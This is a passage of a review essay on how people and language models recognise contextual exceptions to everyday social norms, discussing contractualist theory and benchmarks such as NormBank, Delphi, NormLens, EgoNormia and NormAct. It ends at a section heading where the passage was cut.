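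Jin and colleagues tested language models from 2022 on whether they could predict if most people would allow an exception in 148 such cases. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, got 64% right, but always answering no would have got 61%. In almost 99% of its errors, InstructGPT predicted that people would reject an exception they actually allowed. 79% of its explanations repeated the rule without mentioning what was special about the case. For example, it sometimes ruled out cannonballs even when there was no art class to disturb.

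The researchers then had InstructGPT answer questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose. Its F1 score, which here reflects how well it identified both permitted and forbidden cases, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100, while random guessing scored 49. Accuracy rose only to 66%. The questions mostly made the model less rigid. When asked separately whether an act fitted the rule's purpose, it did no better than chance.

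Models released since then are far better at judging ordinary behaviour, as GPT-4.5's estimates of American ratings showed. They may still lean towards strictness, since the 2025 models that Rai and colleagues tested predicted too much punishment. But neither study tested whether models can decide if a new rule has an exception, which is harder than rating a familiar act in a familiar place.

### Rules as shortcuts to an agreement

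Rules, consequences and universalisation all seem to help people find exceptions. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024) try to explain why the same person would use all three. Contractualism is the philosophical view that morality rests on what people would agree to under fair conditions. Nobody has time to negotiate every encounter, so the theory is that people are "resource-rational", meaning they make good use of limited time and thought, and use simpler methods that usually reach about the same result as negotiation would.

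In a queue, following the rule takes the least thought, and it works for someone buying a sandwich. Replacing a dropped spoon takes a moment's thought about the inconvenience involved. If a stranger offers a million dollars for a blue mailbox, it might be worth imagining a full negotiation. On this account, a rule has an exception when following it would lead to a clearly different result from the one everyone affected would agree to.

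*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies the theory to AI systems. It proposes that a system should aim for what the affected parties would accept after fair deliberation, and use approximations when it lacks the time or computing power to work that out. This approach is attractive partly because no single group gets to impose its values on the rest, and partly because systems that do different work could follow different principles.

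The human theory has many critics. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about outcomes that satisfy John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. In one scenario, more than 80% considered the outcome immoral. An invented example shows how this could happen. A rich man and a poor man will share £100 if they can agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Nash's solution maximises the product of their benefits. If each extra pound is worth the same to the rich man but less and less to the poor man (say his benefit is the square root of what he gets), the poor man gets only about £33, because he is so keen not to leave with nothing.

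A contractualist can answer that fair conditions would stop the rich man from exploiting this. That is a good answer, but it means the theory needs an account of fairness as well as one of bargaining.

Another problem for the theory is how to account for those who can't bargain, such as animals and future generations. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that it doesn't explain people's moral judgments about these groups well, and that rival theories can explain more than Levine and her co-authors admit. A cat can't agree to anything, yet most people think it wrong to kick one for fun. The objection seems to apply equally to an AI system that has to imagine what everyone affected would accept.

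Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, question the choice of ideal. They suggest that people might instead be approximating whatever has the best consequences overall, in which case limited time would still lead people to use rules. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) doubts that mental capacity alone decides which method a person uses. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limits, and they use the commentaries to revise the theory.

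The fishing experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these ideals. More than half the participants let John use the hook no matter how many others wanted it. A contractualist can say that they took a shortcut, and a consequentialist can say that they correctly saw that one hook does no harm. Defenders of either theory could explain almost any answer this way unless they predict beforehand who will use which shortcut, and when.

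## The long tail of contexts that change the verdict

A diner who has dropped his spoon may go to the front of the queue, although no rule about queues covers dropped spoons. Anyone who wants to list such exceptions, or teach them to a machine, needs some idea of how many there are. Ziems and colleagues, whose NormBank collection includes the waiter who may not drink soda on duty, argue that AI systems must handle a *long tail*, meaning many contexts that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of cases.

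The idea is that many different facts can reverse a verdict, and that such facts often turn up in daily life.

Suppose that 5,000 different facts could each make it right to sit close to a stranger on an empty bench. If each turns up on one occasion in a million, together they matter on about 0.5% of occasions, and someone who knew only the ordinary rule would almost never go wrong. If each turns up on one occasion in 20,000, they matter on about 25% of occasions, though the variety is the same. Exceptions can also be frequent without being varied. In a library that holds a story hour every afternoon, the rule about keeping quiet often doesn't apply, but always for the same reason.

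Invented examples are good evidence that many different facts can change the verdict. Other people should agree that a given fact would change it, but nobody needs to have seen it happen. To measure how often the ordinary rule is wrong, researchers would have to check a random sample of real occasions. Rare exceptions can still matter if a mistake would do serious harm, as with the ambulance at the park gate.

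### What NormBank contains

NormBank, published in 2023, is one of the largest attempts to collect the facts that change verdicts. Ziems and colleagues based its structure on Erving Goffman's 1959 comparison of social life to theatre, in which people play roles in front of an audience.

| Part | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | the type of place, such as a restaurant or a bus | 129 |
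| Environment | time, country, weather, noise, crowding and formal restrictions | 404 |
| Role | what someone is there as, such as customer or server | about 5.5 per setting |
| Attribute | age, religion, diet or health, and adjectives such as "dizzy" or "blonde" | 578 |
| Behaviour | what someone is doing | open-ended |

The settings came from a database of common concepts and from labels on film scenes. The language model GPT-3 generated the roles by completing phrases such as "Some roles at a casino". It also generated behaviours, including unexpected ones.

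Ziems and colleagues then hired English-speaking workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker received a setting and a behaviour, and had to describe situations in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a worker might answer that spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is still checking in. Workers described each situation by choosing constraints from drop-down menus and joining them with "and" or "or", and could type in constraints that the menus lacked.

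The result was 155,423 norms covering 70,215 different situations, with an average of 2.63 constraints per norm. Many of these norms reverse one another. People expect a professional dancer to dance, and a child may dance in a hospital waiting room, but an adult visiting a dying relative should not.

The menus covered people's roles much better than their activities. Workers had to type in their own value for only 9% of the constraints about roles, but for 59% of those about what else a person was doing. One can soon list almost everyone who might be in a café, but may never come close to listing everything they might be doing there.

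### 166 million combinations

A situation with one setting, one environmental constraint, one role and one attribute could take this many forms:

129 × 404 × 5.5 × 578 ≈ 166 million

If each person has two attributes instead of one, the total rises to about 48 billion. NormBank's 70,215 situations are a tiny fraction of either total, although the comparison is rough because its situations vary in how many constraints they have.

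The starting figures may be too low. Ziems and colleagues say they took 80 settings from one source and 255 from the other, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 129. They also report 928 different roles, but 129 settings with 5.5 roles each would give only about 710. With 255 settings, the count would be roughly 330 million.

However, most of these combinations don't change what the norms require. A blonde customer in a restaurant on a rainy day follows the same rules as a brunette on a sunny one. The count measures how many situations the menus can describe, not how many need their own verdict. Adding eye colour to the list of attributes would raise the count by millions without creating any new exceptions.

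The number of combinations makes it hard to check every one, but a person who knows that hair colour doesn't affect restaurant manners can ignore it in all of them at once.

### What paid inventors can show

NormBank is good evidence that many different contexts can change the verdict. People with no special training came up with tens of thousands of situations, and could usually find one in which a given behaviour was fine and another in which it was not.

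The collection cannot show how often exceptions occur, because the task required workers to look for situations in which the verdict differed, whether or not these were common. Ziems and colleagues wanted unusual cases because these are harder for AI systems. Workers also earned a bonus for every constraint they added, so the average of 2.63 constraints partly reflects that bonus.

Many of the entries are also doubtful. When other people reviewed a sample, a majority agreed with the label for only 55% of the situations. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One worker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and a reviewer who didn't know the custom marked this as unexpected. If the same share holds for the whole collection, about 85,000 norms would still be correct, which is plenty to show variety.

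The reviewers rated a version of GPT-3 higher, judging 61% of its situations correct. Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 wrote more typical situations. If so, people may agree less about verdicts as situations become more unusual, and some contexts in the tail may have no agreed verdict.

### Estimating the exceptions nobody has seen

Even a perfect random sample would miss some exceptions. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. In an invented example, an observer in a park records 20 occasions when it was right for one person to sit close to another on a half-empty bench, and the reason for each.

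| Reason | Times seen |
|---|---|
| They were friends or relatives | 9 |
| The rest of the bench was wet | 4 |
| Only that end was in the shade | 2 |
| One of them was in tears | 1 |
| One of them had fainted | 1 |
| One of them couldn't read a map | 1 |
| They were sharing a phone charger | 1 |
| One of them was hard of hearing | 1 |

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case will have a new reason is the number of reasons seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases:

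5 ÷ 20 = 25%

This works because we can treat each of the 20 cases as if it were new and check whether the other 19 include the same reason. They do for each of the friends but not for the person who fainted, so that case would have been a surprise. Five of the 20 cases would have been surprises, so about a quarter of new cases should be too.

The estimate gives the chance that an exception has a reason missing from the list, not the number of missing reasons, which could be three or 3,000. If one sitting in ten were an exception, a missing reason would matter in about 2.5% of sittings. With only 20 cases, all these figures are rough.

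The same behavior on the benches can give different estimates, depending on how finely the observer sorts the reasons. If the observer groups the tears, the fainting and the map together as "one of them needed help", only two reasons still appear just once, and the estimate falls from 25% to 10%.

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations for *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short everyday stories. Workers then wrote rules of thumb that each situation brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They wrote 292,000 rules, of which 260,000 were unique.

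Suppose "unique" means that the 292,000 rules included 260,000 different ones. The other 32,000 were then repeats, so at most 32,000 rules appeared more than once, and at least 228,000 appeared exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next rule would be new is then at least 228,000 ÷ 292,000, or about 78%.

But they would be new as strings of words, so "Running a blender at 5am is rude" would count as a different rule from the original. Forbes and colleagues also told the workers to write about distinct ideas and use a moderate level of detail. A rule against refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific, but a rule against being selfish was acceptable. Different instructions would have produced a different estimate from the same situations.

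The situations are more natural than NormBank's, because many come from real people's problems, but they are not a random sample of daily life. People write to Dear Abby when the ordinary rule has failed to settle something, so routine questions, such as whether to thank someone for a lift, rarely appear. The diaries that Price and Bouffard's students kept in the 1970s are better suited to a study of frequency, because they recorded an ordinary day. A modern version could ask people at random moments what they are doing, whether it would normally be acceptable, and whether anything about the occasion changes that.

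### Can a few concerns replace a long list?

The rule against running a blender at 5am has many exceptions. It is not rude if you live alone, if your housemates are away, if they work nights and are having dinner, if the kitchen is in another building, or if the blender is silent. The list could go on indefinitely, but in each case the noise won't disturb anyone.

The opposing view is that most exceptions in the long tail follow from a few concerns, such as harm, inconsiderateness and vulgarity. The tail would then be *compressible*, in the computer science sense, because people could work out a huge number of verdicts from those concerns without storing each one.

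The Global Study of Everyday Norms gives this view some support. Two concerns, inconsiderateness and lack of sense, tracked most of the effect of setting, though perhaps less closely than the study's figures suggest.

The reasons behind exceptions also seem to recur. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used language models to write 578,000 contexts that make an everyday action more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. The contexts often involved safety, commitment, and elderly or vulnerable people, and the reasons often involved distress, compassion or risk. This repetition may reflect the models as much as morality, since a model that tends to produce the same few topics would make any subject look less varied than it is.

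Ziems and colleagues trained a small language model on part of NormBank and tested it on pairs of settings and behaviours that were absent from its training. It chose the right label out of three 75% of the time. This is a further sign that the exceptions follow patterns, because if each were an isolated fact, learning some would help little with the rest. Errors in the labels themselves could account for some of the model's mistakes.

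Arbitrary customs are the hardest to reduce to general rules. In India, many people consider it unclean to eat with the left hand. Even a visitor who cares deeply about not offending anyone can't work this out and has to learn it. Cambodian New Year customs also have to be learned. Exceptions to rules about noise, crowding and danger are probably much easier to derive, because people can see how noise disturbs a sleeper without knowing local customs.

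Compressing many contexts into a short list of concerns also reduces what people have to remember more than what they have to find out. Someone who knows that the blender matters only if it disturbs people still has to find out who is at home and whether they are asleep. They know what to look for, but the facts that could answer the question are as varied as before.

### Delphi and the ugly bear

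Researchers can also change a few words of a situation to test whether a machine responds to the right facts. A well-known early example is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, more than half of them from Social Chemistry 101. They called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank, which is different from NormBank. People could type in any action and read Delphi's verdict.

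Delphi handled many changes of context well. It judged mowing the lawn late at night to be rude, but acceptable for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. It judged ignoring a friend's phone call to be rude, but reasonable just after a fight with that friend. On 259 situations that the researchers had altered by hand, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time. GPT-3 was right 75.4% of the time with three worked examples and 72.6% with 30. GPT-3 tended to keep its default verdict as the researchers added details.

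Delphi also made the opposite mistake and changed its verdict when nothing relevant had changed:

- Practising the drums was okay at noon and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30.
- Killing a bear was wrong, and so was killing a cute bear, but Delphi got an ugly bear wrong.
- Genocide was wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

The last answer suggests how such errors arise. Creating jobs usually accompanies good actions, so Delphi had learned to count it in favour of any action. A person needs to know which facts matter and which judgments they bear on.

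Delphi was particularly weak with numbers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking it about spending on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable and both $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. These answers are in a sensible order, but the limit is too high, somewhere above $15 million.

Delphi's 88.7% accuracy may overstate how reliably it handled small edits, because each situation was scored separately. To show that it can account for an edit, a model has to judge both the original and the edited situation correctly. If 11.3% of single answers are wrong and each error falls in a different pair, both answers are right in only about 77% of pairs.

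The ETHICS benchmark puts some of its questions in groups of four or five that differ only slightly, and gives credit only if a model gets the whole group right. After further training on 100 examples of each kind, Delphi got 56% of the groups about justice right, 50% of those about duties and 30% of those about character. On a harder set of questions, the figures fell to 43%, 31% and 18%.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* rejected the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think, and called Delphi an inconsistent model of what people *ought* to do. Ziems and colleagues pointed out that Delphi disapproved of yelling, which is fine on a roller coaster, and of asking about someone's sex life, which may be part of a doctor's job. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the input didn't mention the roller coaster, and a person who heard only "yelling" might well disapprove too.

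### Facts that strengthen or weaken a verdict

In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues built a general test around small edits. A computer receives a conclusion, usually with the evidence for it, and must decide whether a new fact strengthens or weakens that conclusion. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table. They are probably in a work meeting, but this becomes much less likely when we learn that they are toddlers.

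Part of the test uses rules from Social Chemistry 101 as the conclusions. Workers wrote several facts for each rule, and according to *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), the researchers balanced those that strengthen it with those that weaken it. Here too, the balance comes from the design, whereas most new facts about a real situation probably neither strengthen nor weaken a rule.

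Every fact in the test either strengthens or weakens the conclusion, and a model has no option to call a fact irrelevant. It can therefore score perfectly without having to recognise an irrelevant fact, such as the ugliness of the bear.

Rao and colleagues had computers write the contexts as well as judge them. GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, for 60,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101, but people judged only 56% of its best suggestions valid. The researchers used those suggestions to train a much smaller model, discarded its poor or repetitive answers, and trained it again on the rest. Of every ten contexts the final model suggested for an action, about seven were valid, and between five and six were also different from one another. After stricter filtering, the finished collection covered 115,000 actions, and people judged 86% of a sample of its contexts valid.

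One of the model's errors was to suggest "while in a relationship" as a context for staying up all night, though being in a relationship matters for flirting and not for going without sleep. The 166 million combinations in NormBank's menus must include a great many irrelevant ones like this. The model also treated giving money to someone who is badly off as *less* acceptable than giving it to people in general. A person's poverty makes some acts toward them worse, such as taking advantage of them, but it makes gifts better. Delphi made the same kind of mistake about jobs.

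Facts can also combine. A fire is usually fine on a camping trip, but someone camping in a field of dry grass shouldn't light one, because the danger outweighs the usual permission. The waiter's soda is a harder case, since neither fact alone is a reason against it.

### Which mug?

Small differences of this kind can change what a robot should do when given the same instruction. Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a robot to pass a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. The person wants the clean one if they are serving drinks, but a dirty one if they are washing up.

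In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a test called SNIC from such cases. It has 9,000 scenes in nine equal groups, and each scene has an ambiguous request and five to eight objects. Seven groups depend on a single norm, such as serving with clean things or leaving alone what someone is using. The other two involve a conflict, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty object first.

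The researchers tested 12 language models with three kinds of input: the scene in words, the scene with the same facts in a formal notation, and both of these together with a list of the norms. The table shows how often four of the models chose the intended object.

| Model | Words only | With formal notation | With notation and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
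| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

Abrams and colleagues report that the models were inconsistent even across nearly identical scenes. They don't say how often a model's answer changed between two matched scenes, so the size of the problem is unclear. The table shows a related inconsistency in how models responded to formal notation, which raised one small model's score by 19 points and lowered another's by 22, even though it added no new facts about the scene. Models that did well on some norms tended to do badly on certain others. For example, those that reliably chose clean tools for cooking tended to be worse at prioritizing hazards over dirt.

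GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes once it had the list of norms, so its difficulty was in working out which norm a scene called for, not in applying it. The list had only nine entries, which slightly supports the compressible view, but the researchers had generated all 9,000 scenes from those nine norms. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

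People found the scenes ambiguous too. The researchers first wrote 120 scenes by hand and showed them to 210 participants, who could choose more than one object. In 69 of the scenes, participants chose another object more often than the intended one, and the researchers dropped these. The remaining 51 were the models for the 9,000. Nobody checked the larger set with human participants.

Even in those 51 scenes, people chose the intended object alone in only half of their answers. The share ranged from 31% to 65% depending on the norm. In another third of answers, they chose it along with something else. A person who picked both the clean mug and a dirty one may have known the norm but been unsure whether the speaker had it in mind.

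Kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.11 to 0.22. Agreement was better than these values suggest, because kappa can be near zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The formula counts much of that agreement as what chance would produce. For one norm, kappa was negative even though 88% of answers included the intended object.

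The models' 45% doesn't mean that they fell far short of people, because the two groups answered different sets of scenes and only people could hedge by choosing several objects. A fairer test would give both groups the same pairs of scenes, with the scenes in each pair differing by one fact, and compare how often each group changed its answer. If only half the people switch from the clean mug to a dirty one when the task changes from serving to washing up, a model that doesn't switch hasn't clearly made a mistake.

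## What machines infer from an incomplete scene

A photograph shows a woman lifting a coat off a hook in a café. Nobody can tell from the photograph whether she is stealing the coat, because several kinds of fact that would settle the question are missing.

| What the photograph leaves out | A fact that would clear her |
|---|---|
| Ownership | the coat is hers |
| Consent | the owner asked her to fetch it |
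| Role | she works there and is moving it away from a heater |
| What happened before | she lent the coat to a friend, who has just hung it up |
| Shared history | it is her sister's, and the two always borrow each other's clothes |

If a photograph of a woman taking a coat from a hook would look the same whether or not the coat is hers, a better camera wouldn't help. Most people would still assume she owns it, and they would usually be right, because most people who take a coat from a hook own it. A short clip may reveal more, but only if it starts early enough to show her arriving in the coat.

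Machines can also make mistakes about what the photograph does show. If a man at the next table is half out of his chair and reaching for the coat, a system could detect the man, the chair and the coat but still not infer that the coat is probably his.

### Guessing the relationship

The norms for distance, touch and wording depend on how people are related, which a picture rarely makes explicit. *PIVOTSBench* (2026) claims to be the first test of how well language models that take in images can reason about personal relationships, so the evidence is still thin. It uses YouTube videos and an existing collection of social clips. It argues that categories such as "family" and "colleagues" are too coarse. Two of its examples each show a parent and child, but one pair is cooperating happily and the other is tense and hostile.

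Earp and colleagues found that people's judgments depend partly on the coarse label, so it is still worth having. But a joke that suits the happy parent and child could start an argument between the tense pair.

How much to trust a system's guess about two people's relationship depends on how common each relationship is in that place. The table below uses invented data for 100 pairs of people sharing park benches. Some pairs are strangers and others know each other, and the system identifies 80% of the pairs correctly in both groups.

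| | System answers "know each other" | System answers "strangers" |
|---|---|---|
| 90 pairs who know each other | 72 | 18 |
| 10 pairs of strangers | 2 | 8 |

The system labels 26 pairs as strangers, but 18 of those pairs (69%) know each other. If it flagged everyone in the 26 pairs who sat too close for strangers, most of the flags could be false alarms. A system that ignored the pictures and always answered "know each other" would be right 90% of the time.

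On a commuter train the proportions might be reversed, with 90 pairs of strangers and ten pairs who know each other. The same system would then label 74 pairs as strangers and be right about 72 of them, or 97%. A system's accuracy in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

Mistaking one relationship for another matters more in some cases than in others. Earp and colleagues found that Americans expect similar things of housemates as they do of customers and sellers, so a system that confused the two might still give sensible advice about returning a borrowed £10. Confusing a couple with a brother and sister would be much worse if the question was whether one may kiss the other. A woman helping an old man into his coat could be his daughter or a paid carer. Either may take his arm, but a carer would probably need to get his permission to open his post, while a daughter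 might already have had his permission for years.

### Judging an action from a picture

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure what a picture adds. Its test, NormLens, pairs about 2,200 pictures with actions. Reading a book, for example, is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. Five people from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States judged each pair as "wrong", "okay" or "impossible".

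ChatGPT wrote actions that would be fine in one scene and wrong in another, and software then found a picture to match the second scene. Human judges often disagreed with ChatGPT. Even when they were unanimous, they called only 187 of 934 actions wrong.

The judges were unanimous about 42% of the pairs, gave two different answers for 47%, and gave all three possible answers for the remaining tenth. For example, one judge thought it rude to read a book at a concert, while others found it acceptable or impractical. Some of this disagreement probably reflects different values, but judges could also have filled in missing facts differently, such as whether the person was reading during the performance or during the interval, when it would bother nobody.

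GPT-4 could not view the pictures directly in this experiment, so another model described them in words. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right on the unanimous pairs.

| Correct answer | From the action alone | With a description of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| Okay | 97.4% | 73.7% |
| Impossible | 1.8% | 88.9% |
| Average of the three | 43.2% | 74.7% |

The description raised the average by 31.5 points, but most of the gain came from impossible actions, such as following traffic rules in a place with no traffic. Recognising these takes no knowledge of norms. The average for only the "wrong" and "okay" rows rose from 64.0% to 67.6%. The description made GPT-4 much better at spotting wrong acts but much worse at recognising harmless ones.

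More accurate descriptions didn't clearly help either. When Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT the pictures' original descriptions instead of machine-written ones, it caught more of the wrong acts (80.2% instead of 71.1%) but did worse on the other two categories, and its average fell from 63.9% to 60.7%. ChatGPT had first picked these actions as wrong, so a description closer to the one it had worked from may have made it more likely to give that answer again.

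Models given the pictures directly scored between 34% and 42%, slightly better than the 33.3% that always answering "impossible" would score. These scores give the three categories equal weight. The paper reports that the models did worse than always answering "impossible", but it compares their scores with 42.5%, which is the share of all pairs that answer would get right. All of the models are now several generations old.

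### Wrong answers that are right somewhere else

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses first-person video rather than still pictures. It contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of wearable-camera recordings. Each question requires choosing the most appropriate next action from several options, then the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The person wearing the camera has reasons both to help and to keep a safe distance, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

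A language model wrote the wrong answers. It received a description of the clip, changed the context in three ways and wrote an action suited to each version. Its instructions included this example about a dog.

| Context | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| An owner is walking a dog beside a road (original) | guide it along the pavement on a lead |
| The dog is a stray and the person is a dog trainer | lead it to a shelter with a treat |
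| The dog is tiny and the field is muddy | carry it across |
| The person is blind and the dog is a guide dog | let it lead by its harness |

Every wrong answer is therefore meant to be right in some other scene. Someone who knew all the norms about dogs would still choose a wrong answer if they didn't notice the harness.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification for 53.7% of the questions, while people averaged 92.4%. Always picking the same option would score at most 25.3%. The next table shows how much the models' scores depended on their input.

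| Model | Questions only | With a text description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

The model o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did about as well from the text as Gemini 1.5 Flash did from the video, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had written the text. The text must have contained useful facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o failed to use. This makes it hard to accept Rezaei and colleagues' view that the low scores with text show language can't capture subtle details such as expressions and spatial relationships.

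In the video version, the models received one frame per second and no sound, so they would have missed a spoken request such as "can you hold this?" The model that described the clips to create the questions had instructions to infer the most likely relationship if it couldn't determine the real one, so a guess could enter a question as fact. However, people later watched each clip and checked the answers.

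These scores cover models released up to mid-2025, and a model from late 2026 might do much better. Size alone may not explain much of the difference. *NormViz* (2026), which tested 21 models on pictures of norms from different countries, found only a weak correlation (0.29) between a model's size and its score. It also concludes that countries outside the West are consistently harder, but its results don't fully support this. Of the 21 models, 15 did worse than their own average on the United States, while only three to six did so on each of Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France.

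### What filtering does to the gap

Rezaei and colleagues started with 4,446 candidate questions and rejected 58% of them. They used language models to remove questions that a model could answer without the video, since those don't test whether it can use visual information. This filtering is reasonable, but it makes the gap between models and people larger than it would be on a random set of questions.

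In an invented example, 60 of 100 questions are answerable from the text alone.

| | Model gets right | People get right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions answerable without the video | 57 | 57 |
| 40 questions that need the video | 20 | 36 |
| All 100 | 77% | 93% |
| Only the 40 that need the video | 50% | 90% |

Filtering the questions raises the gap between the model and people from 16 points to 40, although neither has changed. The model's weakness is real, but it affects only two in five questions.

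Without video, three of the four models in the previous table scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing among five options. Removing the questions that models got right by their usual assumptions may explain this, because it leaves a set on which those assumptions tend to be wrong. It also removes some questions that models got right by luck.

The human checks also tended to widen the gap between people and models. Two people had to agree on the best action, and where they didn't, the researchers revised the question or dropped it. This made the official answers more trustworthy but removed many of the cases on which people would have scored badly. NormLens kept its disputed cases and showed how common they can be. The gap of nearly 39 points is therefore good evidence that the 2025 models missed things people notice, but it is a poor measure of how often they would misbehave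 day to day.

### The same stories in words and in pictures

To compare words with pictures fairly, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked the same questions about both versions of 30 stories, a text of about 100 words and a four-panel comic strip. The stories covered knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person.

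Each norm had six versions. In some, a character followed the norm and sometimes received praise. In others, someone broke it and faced no consequences, received gentle advice or was scolded. In the most complicated version, a character also punished bystanders for failing to object.

Five models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They averaged 95.3% on the text and 83.6% on the pictures. GPT-4o did best on both, with 98.75% and 92.5%.

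Six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers, so the scores need to be compared with a baseline for guessing. Only one version in six includes praise, so always answering "no" to the question about praise is right five times out of six. Giving the most common answer to each yes-or-no question would be right 75% of the time, without using the text or the pictures. The score for pictures is not far above 75%, though it also includes the two questions that needed a written answer.

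Some of the loss may come from the comic strips. GPT-4o summarised each story as four scenes and then drew them, so facts could disappear at either step. Praise is easy to state in a sentence but hard to draw, and the models did poorly on the pictures meant to show it.

Two outside readers checked the official answers, set by two of the researchers, for the stories and strips about knocking and queuing. They agreed with 98% to 100% of the answers about the text and 96% of those about the pictures. So for those two norms, most of the information was still present, and the models were probably missing some of it. Nobody outside the team checked the strips about giving up a seat, which seemed to be the hardest for the models.

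Asking a model "what is the norm?" also signals that there is one to look for, while a robot that has to fetch something gets no such cue.

### Following a norm without a reminder

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when nobody mentions norms. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In one, the model has to reach a bin across the road, either by using the crossing or by walking straight through the traffic lanes. The model receives a first-person picture and plans a series of actions, which the simulator carries out.

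GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. In almost half of all trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then added either a general reminder, such as "please follow traffic rules", or the specific rule. The table gives the share of trials in which the three models followed the norm.

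| Norm | No reminder | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't take a friend's things without asking | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Use the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Stay out of someone's bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| All 11 tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

A vague reminder stopped most of the models from taking a friend's drink, so they had clearly learned some of these norms already. Telling them to use the crossing made almost no difference, so they probably failed there for another reason, such as difficulty planning the route.

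A rule could also interfere with the task. When the models had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they both complied and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. The models apparently asked nobody more often, even though someone else was free to help.

The two zeros may partly reflect when the trials ended. Each model determined when its trials ended, and a person who has just mopped a floor might also consider the job done before putting the mop away. Excluding both clean-up tasks raises the average without a reminder to only about 30%, so those tasks don't explain most of the result.

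The right answer is less clear in the bedroom task, where a friend asks a visitor to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. Zhao and colleagues count going in as a violation, but some guests would take the request as permission to look around. Whether a guest may go in depends on what the household allows, which the picture doesn't show. The researchers scored the models against rules they had written for each task, not against what people did in the same scenes.

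They also gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help.

| Help | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Relevant facts about the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

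Giving the model the relevant facts improved compliance almost as much as giving it the rule itself. In the road example, the only fact it received was that a marked crossing was visible between it and the bin. The retrieved norms hardly improved compliance.

The small model took the picture as input and wrote a hint about what mattered in it. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but it had been trained on 1,100 other pictures of the same 11 tasks. It therefore only had to distinguish among 11 familiar norms, which is much easier than recognising a new one. When the small model was not given the picture, the share of trials in which Gemini 3 Pro both reached the goal and followed the norm fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the hints depended on the scene.

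### Seeing a tap and noticing that it matters

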